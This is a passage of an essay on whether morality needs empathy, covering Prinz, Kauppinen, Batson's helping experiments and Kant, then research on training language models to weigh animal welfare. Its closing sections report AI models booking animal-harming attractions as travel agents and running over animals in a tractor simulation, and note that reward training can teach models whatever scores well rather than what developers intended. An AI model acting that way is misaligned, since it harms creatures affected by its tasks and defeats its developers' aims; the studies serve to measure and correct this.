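Kauppinen thinks this explanation is better than any theory on which empathy causes each judgement. He also asks how people came to disapprove of those types of action, and draws his answer from Hume and Smith. Hume noticed that people sympathise more with acquaintances and countrymen than with strangers, yet approve of the same good qualities in China as in England. He concluded that they learn to correct their feelings by taking a point of view that anyone could share, since otherwise they would never agree about anybody's character. Smith described this as the point of view of an imagined impartial spectator.

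Kauppinen calls this, in modern terms, emotion regulation, which means influencing which emotions one has and how strong they are. Suppose a man has to judge a quarrel between his brother and a stranger. He can strengthen his feeling for the stranger by looking at the quarrel from the stranger's side, and weaken his feeling for his brother by setting family loyalty aside. With practice this can become a habit that takes no conscious effort.

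Kauppinen thinks people use this kind of corrected empathy early, to form moral rules. They see a few clear cases of cheating, for example, feel the victims' resentment more or less impartially, and conclude that cheating is wrong. After that, they only have to recognise an act as cheating to judge it wrong, and they can pass the rule on to children who have never empathised with a cheated person. This accounts for the cases of tax evasion and Nero. It can also account for the woman whose property the thief took, because her disapproval is moral if she would also disapprove of the thief stealing from someone else. For cases like the surgeon's, Kauppinen points out that observers can share people's resentment as well as their pain. A person the surgeon kills for his organs has much more to resent than patients who die because the surgeon refused to kill for them.

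Kauppinen cites experiments by Eran Halperin and colleagues as evidence that people can regulate their feelings in something like this way. The researchers showed Israelis slides likely to make them angry with Palestinians, and told some participants to respond like scientists, in a cold and detached manner. Those participants reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies than a control group. A follow-up about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership found a similar effect, which was still present five months later.

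Kauppinen admits that the researchers did not ask participants for moral judgements. A bigger problem is that they asked participants to be emotionally cold. He thinks the participants may have felt less anger on behalf of their own side, but that they are less likely to have felt more empathy for the other side. If so, the result fits Prinz's advice to put empathy aside at least as well as it fits the proposal to correct empathy.

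The origin of moral rules is harder to test. Prinz says children get them from their parents, who got them from their culture. Kauppinen reasonably objects that this doesn't explain why anyone first held such rules, or why people sometimes reject the rules they grew up with. A vivid description of slavery, for example, might lead someone to rethink a conviction that everybody around him shares. But psychologists have offered other explanations of the first rules, including an evolved tendency to condemn behaviour that damages the group and an innate "grammar" of moral principles. Kauppinen grants that if any of these is right, empathy isn't necessary. So Prinz's argument succeeds against the claim that empathy causes every moral judgement, but the origin of moral rules remains an open question.

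### Empathy as a justification

Prinz argues that a cruel act is wrong because of the harm it does, and that sharing the victim's feelings is at best a way for an observer to notice that harm. The act would be just as wrong if the observer were tired and didn't share those feelings. Empathy can seem to justify moral judgements because people often defend them by asking listeners to imagine being the victim.

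Slote holds that an action is wrong if and only if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. He infers that the obligation not to kill civilians face to face is stronger than the obligation not to bomb them, since killing someone at close range takes a greater lack of empathy. Kauppinen tests this with two renegades who each kill an Afghan family to relieve their frustration. One is a soldier who shoots his victims, and the other uses a drone from Miami. Slote's theory implies that the soldier had the stronger obligation not to kill. Kauppinen thinks this is close to absurd, because a family's right not to be killed is the same whether the weapon is a bullet or a missile.

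Kauppinen does think that empathy can support a judgement indirectly. People tend to lose confidence in a conviction when they discover that it comes from favouritism, but they would probably keep it if they discovered that it came from feeling impartially for everyone involved. This is plausible, but it concerns only how far to trust a judgement. Prinz can accept it and still hold that the act is wrong because of the harm.

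### How children learn right from wrong

The idea that children need empathy to develop a moral sense is the hardest for Prinz to dismiss. Suppose a girl pushes a boy over in the playground. If she feels some of his distress, she has a reason to think pushing is bad. Otherwise, she might learn only that teachers punish it.

Prinz thinks this underrates what punishment can teach. The girl will be frightened if the teacher shouts at her, sad if she loses a treat, and ashamed if the other children shun her. Each punishment also makes her afraid of losing the love she depends on. She sees the adults' outrage, too, and will imitate it when another child pushes somebody. In this way she learns to attach bad feelings to hurting people, though she may have stopped thinking about the boy as soon as the punishment began.

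Claudia Passos-Ferreira (2015), in *In defense of empathy*, argues that imitation cannot produce all the emotions that Prinz's own theory requires. A child can catch fear or anger from someone's face, but to acquire guilt she must also grasp what the guilty person feels bad about and what he now wants to do. In Passos-Ferreira's account, newborns copy facial expressions, and by about nine months babies treat their mother's expression as a reaction to whatever she is looking at. From about age two, children play pretend and gradually become able to imagine how things look and feel to someone else. She thinks they need this ability to make guilt, shame and outrage their own. She limits her claim to human beings and accepts that other moral systems might be possible without empathy.

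Much of this is an argument for cognitive empathy. Passos-Ferreira deliberately uses a broad definition that includes taking another person's perspective, and a child could work out what her brother feels guilty about without feeling guilty herself. Passos-Ferreira believes that children also have to share other people's feelings, but her account of how guilt develops supports that claim less well.

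Prinz's account also has difficulty explaining why children think some of the acts they are punished for would be wrong even if they were allowed. Developmental psychologists following Elliot Turiel ask children whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. From about the age of three, children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it but that pulling someone's hair would not. Punishment alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since teachers punish both. Kauppinen suggests that empathy does, since a child who imagines having her hair pulled will resent it, while nobody resents another person's odd socks. But he notes that disgust seems to have the same effect. For example, some people think it is wrong to spit into a glass of water before drinking it, whatever anyone in authority says.

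Prinz also argues that children can tell the two kinds of rule apart before they are three, whereas a 1979 study by Nancy Eisenberg-Berg shows that empathy doesn't actively enter their moral reasoning until high school. The philosopher Emma Borg examines this study in *From ape empathy to human morality?* (2014). Eisenberg-Berg gave 125 schoolchildren four stories in which one party's needs conflicted with another's. In one, a poor village with just enough food for itself has to decide whether to feed a neighbouring village that has lost its crops in a flood. Small children may find it hard to put themselves in the position of a village, but second-graders still often gave reasons such as "because he's hungry", which Eisenberg-Berg regarded as a primitive form of empathy. Borg adds that children comfort one another from about the age of one.

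Borg's criticisms defeat the argument from timing, but they don't show that empathy is necessary. A child who wants to help someone "because he's hungry" may be concerned for him without feeling hungry or miserable herself. Borg claims only that empathy could still be necessary, and perhaps for just one part of morality, helping people in need when no rule settles the matter, which is the part closest to compassion.

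### Psychopaths

If children need empathy to develop moral judgement, then psychopaths, who seem to have very little empathy all their lives, should judge badly. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave psychopathic criminals Turiel's test of whether people can tell moral rules from conventional ones. They said that every transgression would be wrong even if an authority allowed it, and they rarely mentioned harm to the victim when explaining why something was wrong. Blair concluded that they could not tell the two kinds of rule apart, and were calling everything wrong to make a good impression.

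Blair proposed that other people's distress normally makes a child feel bad and stop what she is doing, and that psychopaths lack this response. Prinz doubts that any such mechanism for inhibiting violence exists. In *Not By Empathy Alone* he points out that psychopaths' offences are not limited to violence, and that their emotions are shallow in general. Someone who feels little fear will not mind punishment much, and someone who feels little sadness will not mind losing a parent's affection. Shallow emotions would also leave a psychopath with little emotion to share, so they could cause both his lack of empathy and his poor moral judgement. Passos-Ferreira replies that weak emotions could still lead to poor judgement by weakening empathy. Studies of psychopaths can't easily separate these explanations, because the people in them have both shallow emotions and a lack of empathy.

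The philosopher Elisa Aaltola has tried to separate these explanations by comparing types of psychopath. As Kauppinen reports, she argues that some are hot-headed and aggressive, which doesn't fit Prinz's picture of generally weak emotion. Others are intelligent and very controlled, which doesn't fit the theory that psychopaths judge badly because they reason badly. The two types share a lack of empathy. Kauppinen finds this plausible, but notes that researchers have studied the controlled type less than psychopaths in prison, and thinks any definite conclusion would be premature.

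Later research has also cast doubt on whether psychopaths' moral judgement is impaired at all. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed offenders 16 transgressions and required them to label eight as wrong even if no authority forbade them, so nobody could make a good impression by labelling them all that way. Offenders with high total psychopathy scores did no worse than those with low scores, but the part of the score that measures emotional deficits did predict performance on its own.

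The type of harm may also matter. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired people's judgements about frightening others but had very little effect on judgements about physical harm. One possible reason is that everybody learns a rule against hitting people, while judging whether it is acceptable to frighten someone requires more sensitivity to how that person will feel.

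Research on moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, also gives no simple answer. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) say the link between psychopathic traits and a preference for saving the greater number is small and inconsistent. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that measure people's sensitivity to consequences separately from their sensitivity to moral norms. It reports a very robust finding that people with more psychopathic traits are less sensitive to norms, but says findings on sensitivity to consequences vary between samples.

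If psychopaths turned out to have normal moral judgement, that would count against the claim that children need empathy to develop it, but it would also be a problem for Prinz. On his view, moral judgements consist of emotions, so people with shallow emotions should have trouble making them. He could answer that shallow emotions are still emotions, or that psychopaths only repeat what others have taught them to say.

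### Autistic people

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people, whom researchers had also described as lacking empathy. Many autistic people are conscientious and do not seem to share the psychopath's indifference to right and wrong. Kennett argued that the moral thinking of high-functioning autistic people supports Kant against Hume. On a Kantian view, people can be moral by recognising reasons and duties, without sharing anyone's feelings.

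Her argument depends on autistic people lacking affective empathy, and the evidence for that has become much less clear. Many researchers now think autistic people have more trouble working out what others feel than sharing the feeling once they know about it. Results on affective empathy conflict. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* mentions some studies that found more affective empathy in autistic people, particularly personal distress, and others that found less or no difference. In *Empathy and Autism*, which used an online questionnaire, autistic people reported less affective empathy for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

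Some researchers attribute autistic people's low empathy scores to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that is common in autism but distinct from it. *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia* found that alexithymia explained part of the difference, but autistic traits predicted low empathy better.

Autistic and non-autistic people also misunderstand each other, which researchers call the double empathy problem. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public videos of people describing emotional events in their lives. The viewers found it harder to follow the emotions of autistic speakers than of non-autistic ones. *The social self* describes a study in which autistic people passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic people did, while mixed pairs did worse. So when an autistic person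 misreads a non-autistic one, the cause may partly be how different they are, not necessarily a general lack of empathy.

There is also disagreement about how autistic people make moral judgements. Kauppinen describes a 2011 study in which Tiziana Zalla and colleagues found that autistic adults could tell moral rules from conventional ones. The comparison group also distinguished moral wrongs from merely disgusting acts, but the autistic adults did not, and they seldom mentioned the victim's welfare. Other studies found that autistic people judged accidental harm to be about as bad as deliberate harm. These results suggest that a person needs to take other people's perspectives to judge some cases well, since whether someone meant to do harm is a fact about his mind. They are much weaker evidence about whether a person also needs to share feelings.

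Kennett may be right that some people are moral through reason and conscience, with little shared feeling. Research on autistic people as a group doesn't establish this, because many of them evidently share others' feelings. It gives even less support to the idea that people can make moral judgements without any emotion, since autistic people feel anger, fear and happiness like anyone else.

### Empathy scores and aggression

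Psychologists have also asked whether ordinary differences in empathy, rather than those linked to psychopathy or autism, go with differences in behaviour. In *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014), Vachon, Lynam and Johnson combined 106 results from published and unpublished studies of adults, including students, criminals and the general public. They measured the correlation between empathy and aggression, where 0 means no relation and −1 would mean that aggression fell along a straight line as empathy rose.

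| Type of aggression | Correlation with empathy |
|---|---|
| Overall | −0.11 |
| Verbal | −0.20 |
| Physical | −0.12 |
| Sexual | −0.09 |

Overall, differences in empathy scores account for only about 1% of the differences in aggression. Vachon and colleagues found this surprising, because many treatment programmes for aggressive offenders try to increase empathy.

Poor measurement may partly explain the weak result. Most of the studies used one of a few questionnaires in which people described their own empathy, and aggressive people may not know or admit how little they have. Vachon and colleagues call for other kinds of measures and a new definition of what to measure. Another meta-analysis, *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014), separated the two kinds of empathy in 38 studies with 6,631 participants. The gap between offenders and non-offenders was 0.43 standard deviations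 for cognitive empathy and only 0.19 for affective empathy.

These findings count against the view that more shared feeling would make people much less violent. They bear only indirectly on moral judgement, because a person can know that it is wrong to hit someone and do it anyway. They also come mostly from people with at least some empathy, so they can't show what someone who had never had any would be like.

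### Judging without any emotion

On Prinz's theory, a system without emotions could predict which actions people would condemn, and call those actions "wrong", without judging anything to be wrong.

But his examples against empathy do not depend on this theory. The pickpocket and the tax evader show that people can condemn an act without sharing a victim's feelings, but not that people have to be angry when they condemn it. Plenty of people seem to disapprove of tax evasion calmly. The view that moral judgements consist of feelings also faces an old difficulty about logic. Most people would accept that if it is wrong to read a friend's letters, it is wrong to pay somebody else to read them. They can follow that reasoning, and use it in an argument, without feeling anything about letters.

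Critics also doubt that Prinz can reject empathy and keep the other emotions. He thinks empathy is inherently biased because it links one individual to another, while anger can be directed at a type of action wherever it occurs. Passos-Ferreira replies that outrage has its own distortions and can lead to lynchings. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) similarly argues that emotions in general respond to particular situations rather than universal principles.

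The same article imagines a robot whose makers have taught it moral principles. It can apply them and even act on the results, but to the robot they are just another program. The article concludes that moral competence requires more than judgement, including feeling bound by what others demand and having preferences that are not purely selfish. Prinz would agree that the robot lacks something, but he would say that without emotions it isn't making moral judgements at all.

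Other theories make it easier for the robot to qualify as making moral judgements. Neosentimentalists think that judging an act wrong means judging that a feeling such as anger would be warranted. A calm person can make that judgement, and perhaps so could something that has never been angry, if it understood what makes anger warranted. Kantians think that recognising the right reasons is enough for moral judgement. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks people judge by applying rules and need not feel anything at the time. On his view, a machine could perhaps apply the rules too, though the rules would have lasted only because they suited creatures with feelings.

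## What moves a helper who does not share the feeling

A man may understand his friend's fear the evening before her operation, conclude that it matters and that it would be wrong to leave her alone, and still stay at home and watch television. This would not have surprised David Hume, who thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

### Hume on reason and desire

In the *Treatise*, Hume concludes that reason is "the slave of the passions". He argues that reasoning can only show how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or what causes what, and that neither kind of discovery makes people act unless they already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes. A patient who learns that a drug will stop his pain takes it because he minds the pain.

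If he is right, the man watching television needs a desire as well as a judgement. Shared feeling could give him that desire, because if his friend's fear frightens him, he has a reason to want it to stop. A defender of rational compassion has to explain what else could give him the desire.

Hume's theory allows for several answers, because it includes calm passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. He thought people know these passions more by their effects than by how they feel. A man who gets up at five to drive his friend to the hospital, and notices only that he is tired, could be acting on a calm passion. So Bloom can agree with Hume about reason and still deny that a good helper has to be upset.

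Many later philosophers have gone further and defined desire by what it does. They say a belief should change to fit the world, while a desire disposes someone to change the world to fit it. A desire in this sense need not feel like anything. Others think Hume was wrong about reason. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognising a reason can itself produce a desire. If the man sees that his friend's fear is a reason to go, seeing this may make him want to go. This is hard to test against Hume's view, since Hume could always say that some older desire was at work.

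### Guilt, anger and anticipated satisfaction

Prinz thinks moral judgements consist of emotions, and emotions move people, so the judgement itself can supply the motive. In the extracts in *Not By Empathy Alone*, he points out that guilt makes people want to repair what they have done, and that people avoid acts they expect to feel guilty about. Anger makes them want to stop or punish wrongdoers. People also look forward to feeling pleased with themselves after doing something good.

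He argues that these emotions move people more than empathy does. In a 1969 experiment, people who believed they had given electric shocks to an innocent person later made more than three times as many fundraising calls as people who had given none. In economic games, angry players pay to punish others who fail to cooperate. In a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 87.5% of people who found a dime in a phone booth helped a passer-by pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who found no dime.

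The dime result is too strong to rely on, and James Weyant and Russell Clark found no such effect when they repeated the experiment in 1977. Prinz also cites a more believable result from a 1978 experiment by Weyant, in which people who had just done well on an easy test were almost twice as likely as others to volunteer to collect door to door for a charity. But it would be odd to rely on a good mood to motivate someone to help a friend who is facing surgery.

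The other emotions don't fit her case well either. Anger needs someone to blame, and nobody has wronged her. Even when someone is to blame, an angry person may be more eager to punish him than to sit with his victim. Guilt may get the man to the hospital, but if he finds a good enough excuse for staying at home, he will stop feeling guilty and have no reason to visit.

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler noticed a different problem with anticipated satisfaction as an explanation. People enjoy getting something mostly because they wanted it. If the man expects to be glad when his friend is calmer, he presumably already wants her to be calmer, so the expected gladness can't fully explain that desire.

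That leaves concern, duty and a settled desire for other people's welfare. Unlike concern, a settled desire can persist when the feeling isn't there. Someone who wants his friend to recover from her illness still wants this while he is asleep or thinking about something else. The desire can also extend to people he will never meet, which is how Bloom seems to understand an honest desire for a better world. But it may be too weak to make anyone act. Bloom, for example, has difficulty making himself help people on the other side of the world.

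### Batson's electric-shock experiments

Researchers have done much more experimental work on concern, thanks mainly to Daniel Batson. He wanted to know whether people who feel concern for someone in need are helping for that person's sake or their own. The two motives are hard to tell apart because helping someone usually also ends the helper's discomfort at watching that person suffer.

Batson and colleagues separated them in 1981 by giving people another way to end their discomfort. A student watched a recording of an actress, believing it was a live broadcast of a young woman named Elaine receiving electric shocks at random intervals while trying to remember numbers. After two trials Elaine, who was plainly suffering, explained that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. An assistant then suggested that the student might take her place for the remaining trials.

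Some students knew they had to watch only the first two trials, so they could refuse to help and leave. Others expected to watch all ten. If a student mainly wants to stop feeling bad, leaving should work as well as helping, so she should help less when she can leave. If she wants Elaine's suffering to stop, leaving won't achieve that, so being able to leave shouldn't make her help less.

To vary how much the students felt for Elaine, Batson's team showed them a questionnaire about her values and interests. It made Elaine seem either very similar to the student or very different, on the theory that people feel more for those who resemble them.

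A second experiment varied the feelings more directly. Students took a harmless capsule, supposedly for another study. Some were told it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so when they watched Elaine they could attribute any tenderness to the capsule and interpret the rest of their reaction as distress. Others were told it would make them uneasy, so they could attribute their distress to the capsule and interpret the rest as concern.

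| Students | Offered to take the shocks when they could leave | Offered when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |
| Interpreted their reaction as distress | 33% | 75% |
| Interpreted their reaction as concern | 83% | 58% |

The students who felt little for Elaine, or felt mostly distress, often left if they could. Those who felt concern mostly offered to help even when leaving was easy. Batson inferred that concern produces altruistic motivation, a desire for another person's welfare as an end in itself.

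Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 students, all of them women, so 91% means ten people out of eleven. The fall from 83% to 58% among the concerned students could easily be chance, and no theory here predicts it. But Batson's team found much the same pattern in later experiments with different victims, including a student with two broken legs who needed lecture notes.

A student who is free to leave the room may still help Elaine to avoid feeling guilty later or to earn the experimenters' approval. Batson spent much of the 1980s testing such explanations. In one experiment, people who felt concern for a victim were cheered as much by learning that she no longer needed help as by helping her themselves. If they had mainly wanted to feel proud of themselves, her rescue by other means should have disappointed them.

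### Sadness, oneness and cost

Robert Cialdini was Batson's most persistent critic. In 1987 he and his colleagues argued that feeling for a victim makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. They gave some participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so the participants believed helping couldn't improve it. These people helped less, even if they had felt concern. Batson's team replied with an experiment in which some participants expected to watch a cheerful film afterwards, so they didn't need to help to feel better. Those who felt concern helped just as much as concerned participants who expected no such film.

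Cialdini raised a more interesting challenge in 1997, when he suggested that the conditions that make people feel for someone, such as similarity or closeness, also blur the line between that person and themselves. If I see part of myself in you, I am partly helping myself when I help you, so it is unclear whether my motive is altruistic. He and his colleagues asked students to imagine a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble, for example after an eviction, and to say how much help they would give. The students also reported their concern and their sense of oneness with the person, partly by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Once the researchers controlled for oneness, concern predicted little except minor help.

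Batson objected that the students were only guessing what they would do for people who weren't really in trouble. In his own experiments the same year, participants heard about a student in need who attended either their own university or a rival one. Those encouraged to imagine her feelings felt more concern and helped more, whichever university she attended, and measures of how much they felt merged with her didn't explain the effect.

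The philosopher Joshua May has also argued that the idea of merging is hard to make sense of. Few people literally think they are someone else. A student who offers to take Elaine's shocks must know that Elaine is the one being shocked, or the offer would be pointless. If oneness only means feeling close to someone, it looks more like an explanation of why people care about each other than a reason to call their caring selfish.

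A more serious worry is that empathy may not move people to help when helping is hard. Prinz cites an analysis by Cialdini's group that found only a weak link between empathy and helping, and only when helping was easy. He says that empathic people are no more likely than others to help if they have to do even as little as cross a street. The Elaine experiments suggest that this is too strong, since helping Elaine meant agreeing to take electric shocks. But in 1983 Batson's team found that when they described the shocks as clearly painful, students who reported more concern than distress no longer behaved as altruism predicts. The team wrote that self-concern easily crushes concern for others.

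A helper's motives can be mixed, too. The man at the hospital may want his friend to be less afraid and also want her to think well of him. Batson accepts this and claims only that another person's welfare can be one of the things a helper wants for its own sake, and that being pleased afterwards doesn't make pleasure the goal. His experiments make that quite plausible, though they can't rule out every possible selfish motive.

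### What Batson measured

Batson usually measures this concern by asking participants how sympathetic, compassionate, soft-hearted, warm, tender and moved they feel. None of these words describes the state of Elaine, who is hurting and dreads the next shock. Even so, people often cite his work as proof that empathy makes us kind, because he calls the concern "empathic".

Batson's measure of distress uses words such as "alarmed", "upset" and "troubled", which are closer to what Elaine herself might report. The distressed students were the ones who tended to leave. Prinz notes that the concern Batson studied is not empathy as Prinz defines it. So Bloom can use Batson's results at least as easily as his opponents can.

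Prinz reports a similar contrast in children. In a 1989 study by Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues, children who looked at someone in need with a wrinkled brow, a sign of concerned attention, were more likely to help, while those who showed the same emotion as the person were not. Adults who looked sad during a film about a mother whose children had been in a car crash were slightly more willing to help her with yard work later. Prinz also cites a 1982 meta-analysis that found no correlation between empathy and helping in children, but a 1987 one by Eisenberg and Paul Miller found modest positive correlations for some measures of empathy.

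Sharing a feeling might still be one way to become concerned. In many of his experiments, Batson aroused concern by asking people to imagine how the victim felt, and some of them may have felt a little of it themselves. In 1997, he and two colleagues compared this with asking people to imagine how they would feel in the victim's place. Imagining the victim's feelings produced mostly concern, while imagining oneself in the victim's place also produced a good deal of distress. So the kind of imagining closest to reliving the victim's situation seems to add distress, which is a less reliable motive for helping than concern.

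As far as Batson could tell, everyone who helped in these experiments felt something. The experiments show that people can help without sharing the other person's feeling, but they don't show whether people can help without concern. Concern also has faults. Batson later found, for example, that it could lead people to act unfairly when they were able to move a sick child up a waiting list.

### Kant's philanthropist

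In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a philanthropist who feels no concern for the people he helps. The man has always enjoyed making others happy, but his own grief has extinguished his sympathy. He can still help people in distress, but he is too taken up with his own troubles to be touched by theirs. He tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps them because it is his duty. Kant says the man's action then has genuine moral worth for the first time.

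Kant removes the philanthropist's sympathy, much as an experimenter would, to show that a different motive is enough to make him help. While the philanthropist was cheerful, he did what he liked doing, and it happened to be right. On another day the same warmth might have led him to do a favour for someone who didn't deserve it. Kant isn't claiming that it is better to help coldly, though readers often take him to mean that.

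A follower of Hume will say that Kant's philanthropist must still want something, perhaps to be a decent man. Kant himself thinks that recognising a duty produces a feeling, which he calls respect. Reason produces this feeling, whereas fear and liking come from what a person happens to want. The philanthropist comes closer than Batson's students to showing that people can help without emotion, but on Kant's own theory he still feels respect.

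He is also fictional, and real people are not always so dutiful. In another of Batson's experiments, participants had to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger, and only one of the tasks came with a chance of a prize. Most of them thought that tossing a coin was fair. But among those who tossed one, far more than the half expected by chance ended up with the better task. They cared more about seeming fair, at least to themselves, than about giving the stranger an equal chance.

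Michael Stocker raised another complaint about duty in 1976. He imagined a patient who is delighted by a friend's repeated hospital visits until the friend explains that he comes because he thinks it is his duty. Most patients would be disappointed, even though the friend came every time.

Kant later gave feeling a larger role. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says we have an indirect duty to cultivate our sympathetic feelings, so we should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or places where poor people live to spare ourselves the painful feelings they arouse. He thinks nature gave us sympathetic feelings to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

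Kant wants people to cultivate an active willingness to share in others' feelings, controlled by reason and used to help them. He does not want people simply to catch each other's misery. He compares that kind of sympathy to warmth or a contagious disease, which spreads between people who live close together. He argues, much as Bloom might, that if a friend is suffering and I can't help him, letting his pain infect me makes two people suffer instead of one, and there can't be a duty to add to the evils in the world.

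### What could do the work of a motive in an AI system

Kant thought duty might need help from feeling. A system without feelings would need something else to move it to act on information about suffering.

A language model can produce the sentence "she is afraid of the anaesthetic" without going on to say anything kind. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from the text so far and its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If training changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely, across many kinds of situation, to mention someone's suffering and to choose the action that reduces it, the model then has a disposition to give weight to others' welfare. This disposition does some of what a desire does, as later philosophers defined desire, but whether it counts as caring is a separate question.

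Developers can create such a disposition by training the model on chosen documents. The model predicts each token of a document, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. If thousands of documents describe AI assistants that take animals into account, the model gets better at predicting such text. Since it also produces an assistant's replies by predicting text, its replies may start to take animals into account too.

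Another method is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model writes several answers to the same question, a separate program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to write a good answer in advance, but the model learns to do whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers intended.

### Training a model to consider animals

The research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) has tried both methods. It works mostly on compassion for animals, partly because developers give animals so little attention in ordinary training that any effect is easier to see. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) defines a compassionate model without mentioning feeling, as one that consistently chooses outputs and actions that create welfare and avoid harm, and does so widely rather than for a favoured few.

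Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 2,500 synthetic documents in the style of institutional reports. Another AI model wrote the documents from a template built around the claim that empathy for other creatures comes naturally to an AI whose training has made it helpful, harmless and honest. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider and linked it with good results, but contained no instruction to care about animals. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions paired with compassionate answers.

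Both models then took ANIMA, a test of 26 questions about matters such as farming, wildlife and imaginary species. An AI judge marked each answer pass or fail on up to 13 points, such as whether it offered a less harmful alternative when one was cheap, and whether it mentioned large harms to animals when the user had not asked about them. Refusals to discuss the subject scored badly.

| Ordinary training afterwards | Model trained on documents | Model trained on questions and answers |
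|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better than the questions and answers at first, but the advantage was gone after training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list survival through later training among their contributions, but these scores don't support that claim. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents gave the model 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the questions and answers gave it only 0.19 million.

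Oddly, the second model's score rose by 10 points as its training unrelated to animals increased from 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The test may partly measure how well a model answers questions of any kind. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet compared the AI judge's marks with those of human experts.

One result did last through ordinary training. Models trained on documents about animals also scored higher on a short test of compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than a habit of mentioning animals.

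The wording of the documents matters too. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) trained two small models on sets of 100 short passages about animals. The passages came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether they used moral words. Both models then compared 50 pairs of answers to questions about animal welfare. In each pair, one answer took the animals' side and the other acknowledged their welfare but reached a different conclusion.

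In the smaller model, moral vocabulary, emotion words and confident claims all strengthened the preference for the animals' side compared with passages that lacked them. Hedging and concrete sensory detail, such as a worker hearing an animal's claws scrape against a metal duct, weakened it. Vivid detail often helps people to feel for a victim, but the models moved further towards the animals' side when the text stated a moral position. The effects were mostly smaller in the larger model. Both models already favoured the animals' side on 48 of the 50 items before training. Training on text about animals could weaken that preference as well as strengthen it, and many versions of the smaller model ended up favouring the animals' side less strongly than when they started.

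### How helpfulness training weakens compassion

Ordinary training does more damage in some cases than in others. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that CaML had already trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. The model scored 60.2% on the English questions of a later version of ANIMA. The researchers then trained each copy of it either to be a helpful general assistant or to write computer code, using either examples or rewards.

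| Further training | With 5,000 examples | With 1,500 reward-training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Training on coding examples left the compassion score roughly unchanged, while training on helpful answers greatly reduced it. Reward training lowered the score in both cases.

One test question came from an Australian farmer who was considering culling the wild horses on his land. The model trained on helpful examples recommended culling and fencing and gave a budget per head. The one trained on coding examples also called culling the quickest method, but it noted that killing horses humanely is difficult and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

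Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve giving opinions and advice, and so overlap inside the model. They think coding is largely separate. They did not look inside the model to check. Another possible reason is that users rarely ask about the interests of animals, so a model trained to give people what they ask for learns to leave those interests out.

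Some of the loss may be unrelated to compassion. On control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't suffer, the score fell from 56% to 22% after training on helpful examples. The helpfulness data were poor and may have made the model worse at reasoning in general. The researchers also didn't try a third subject, such as mathematics, which could have shown whether helpfulness is unusually harmful or coding unusually harmless. They used different scoring programs for the two kinds of reward training, so those results don't isolate the effect of the subject.

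A second test of general moral reasoning gave a much less stable result. The coding model beat the helpful one by 25.5 points on 67 English questions, but its lead in English was 2.8 points in a run that also included Hindi and Malay questions.

### From answers to actions

Batson would have learned little by asking students whether they cared about Elaine. Similarly, tests of what a model writes about animals don't show what it will do when it has tools to act with, as *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out. In that study, models acted as travel agents in 12 scenarios. In each one, a customer was keen on a destination, and the most relevant attraction harmed animals, such as an elephant trek or a dolphin show. CaML reports that every leading model it tested booked the harmful option more than half the time.

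*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Batson's method by making it take fuel to spare an animal. Nine models each ran two tractors harvesting corn in a simulated game. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel, swerve and use a stated amount, or leave the pasture and use more. Swerving usually took 2 units from a supply of about 200, and no tractor ever ran out. A fresh copy of the model made each decision, with no memory of earlier ones.

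In the main version, the instructions said the crew would be scored on harvest, teamwork and morality, but didn't say what counted as moral or mention animals. GPT-5.6 Terra ran down 0.4% of the animals it met and still brought in the best harvest. GPT-4o mini ran down 98.8%, and one of its messages to the crew read "Driving on the opossum!" Every model almost always avoided rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

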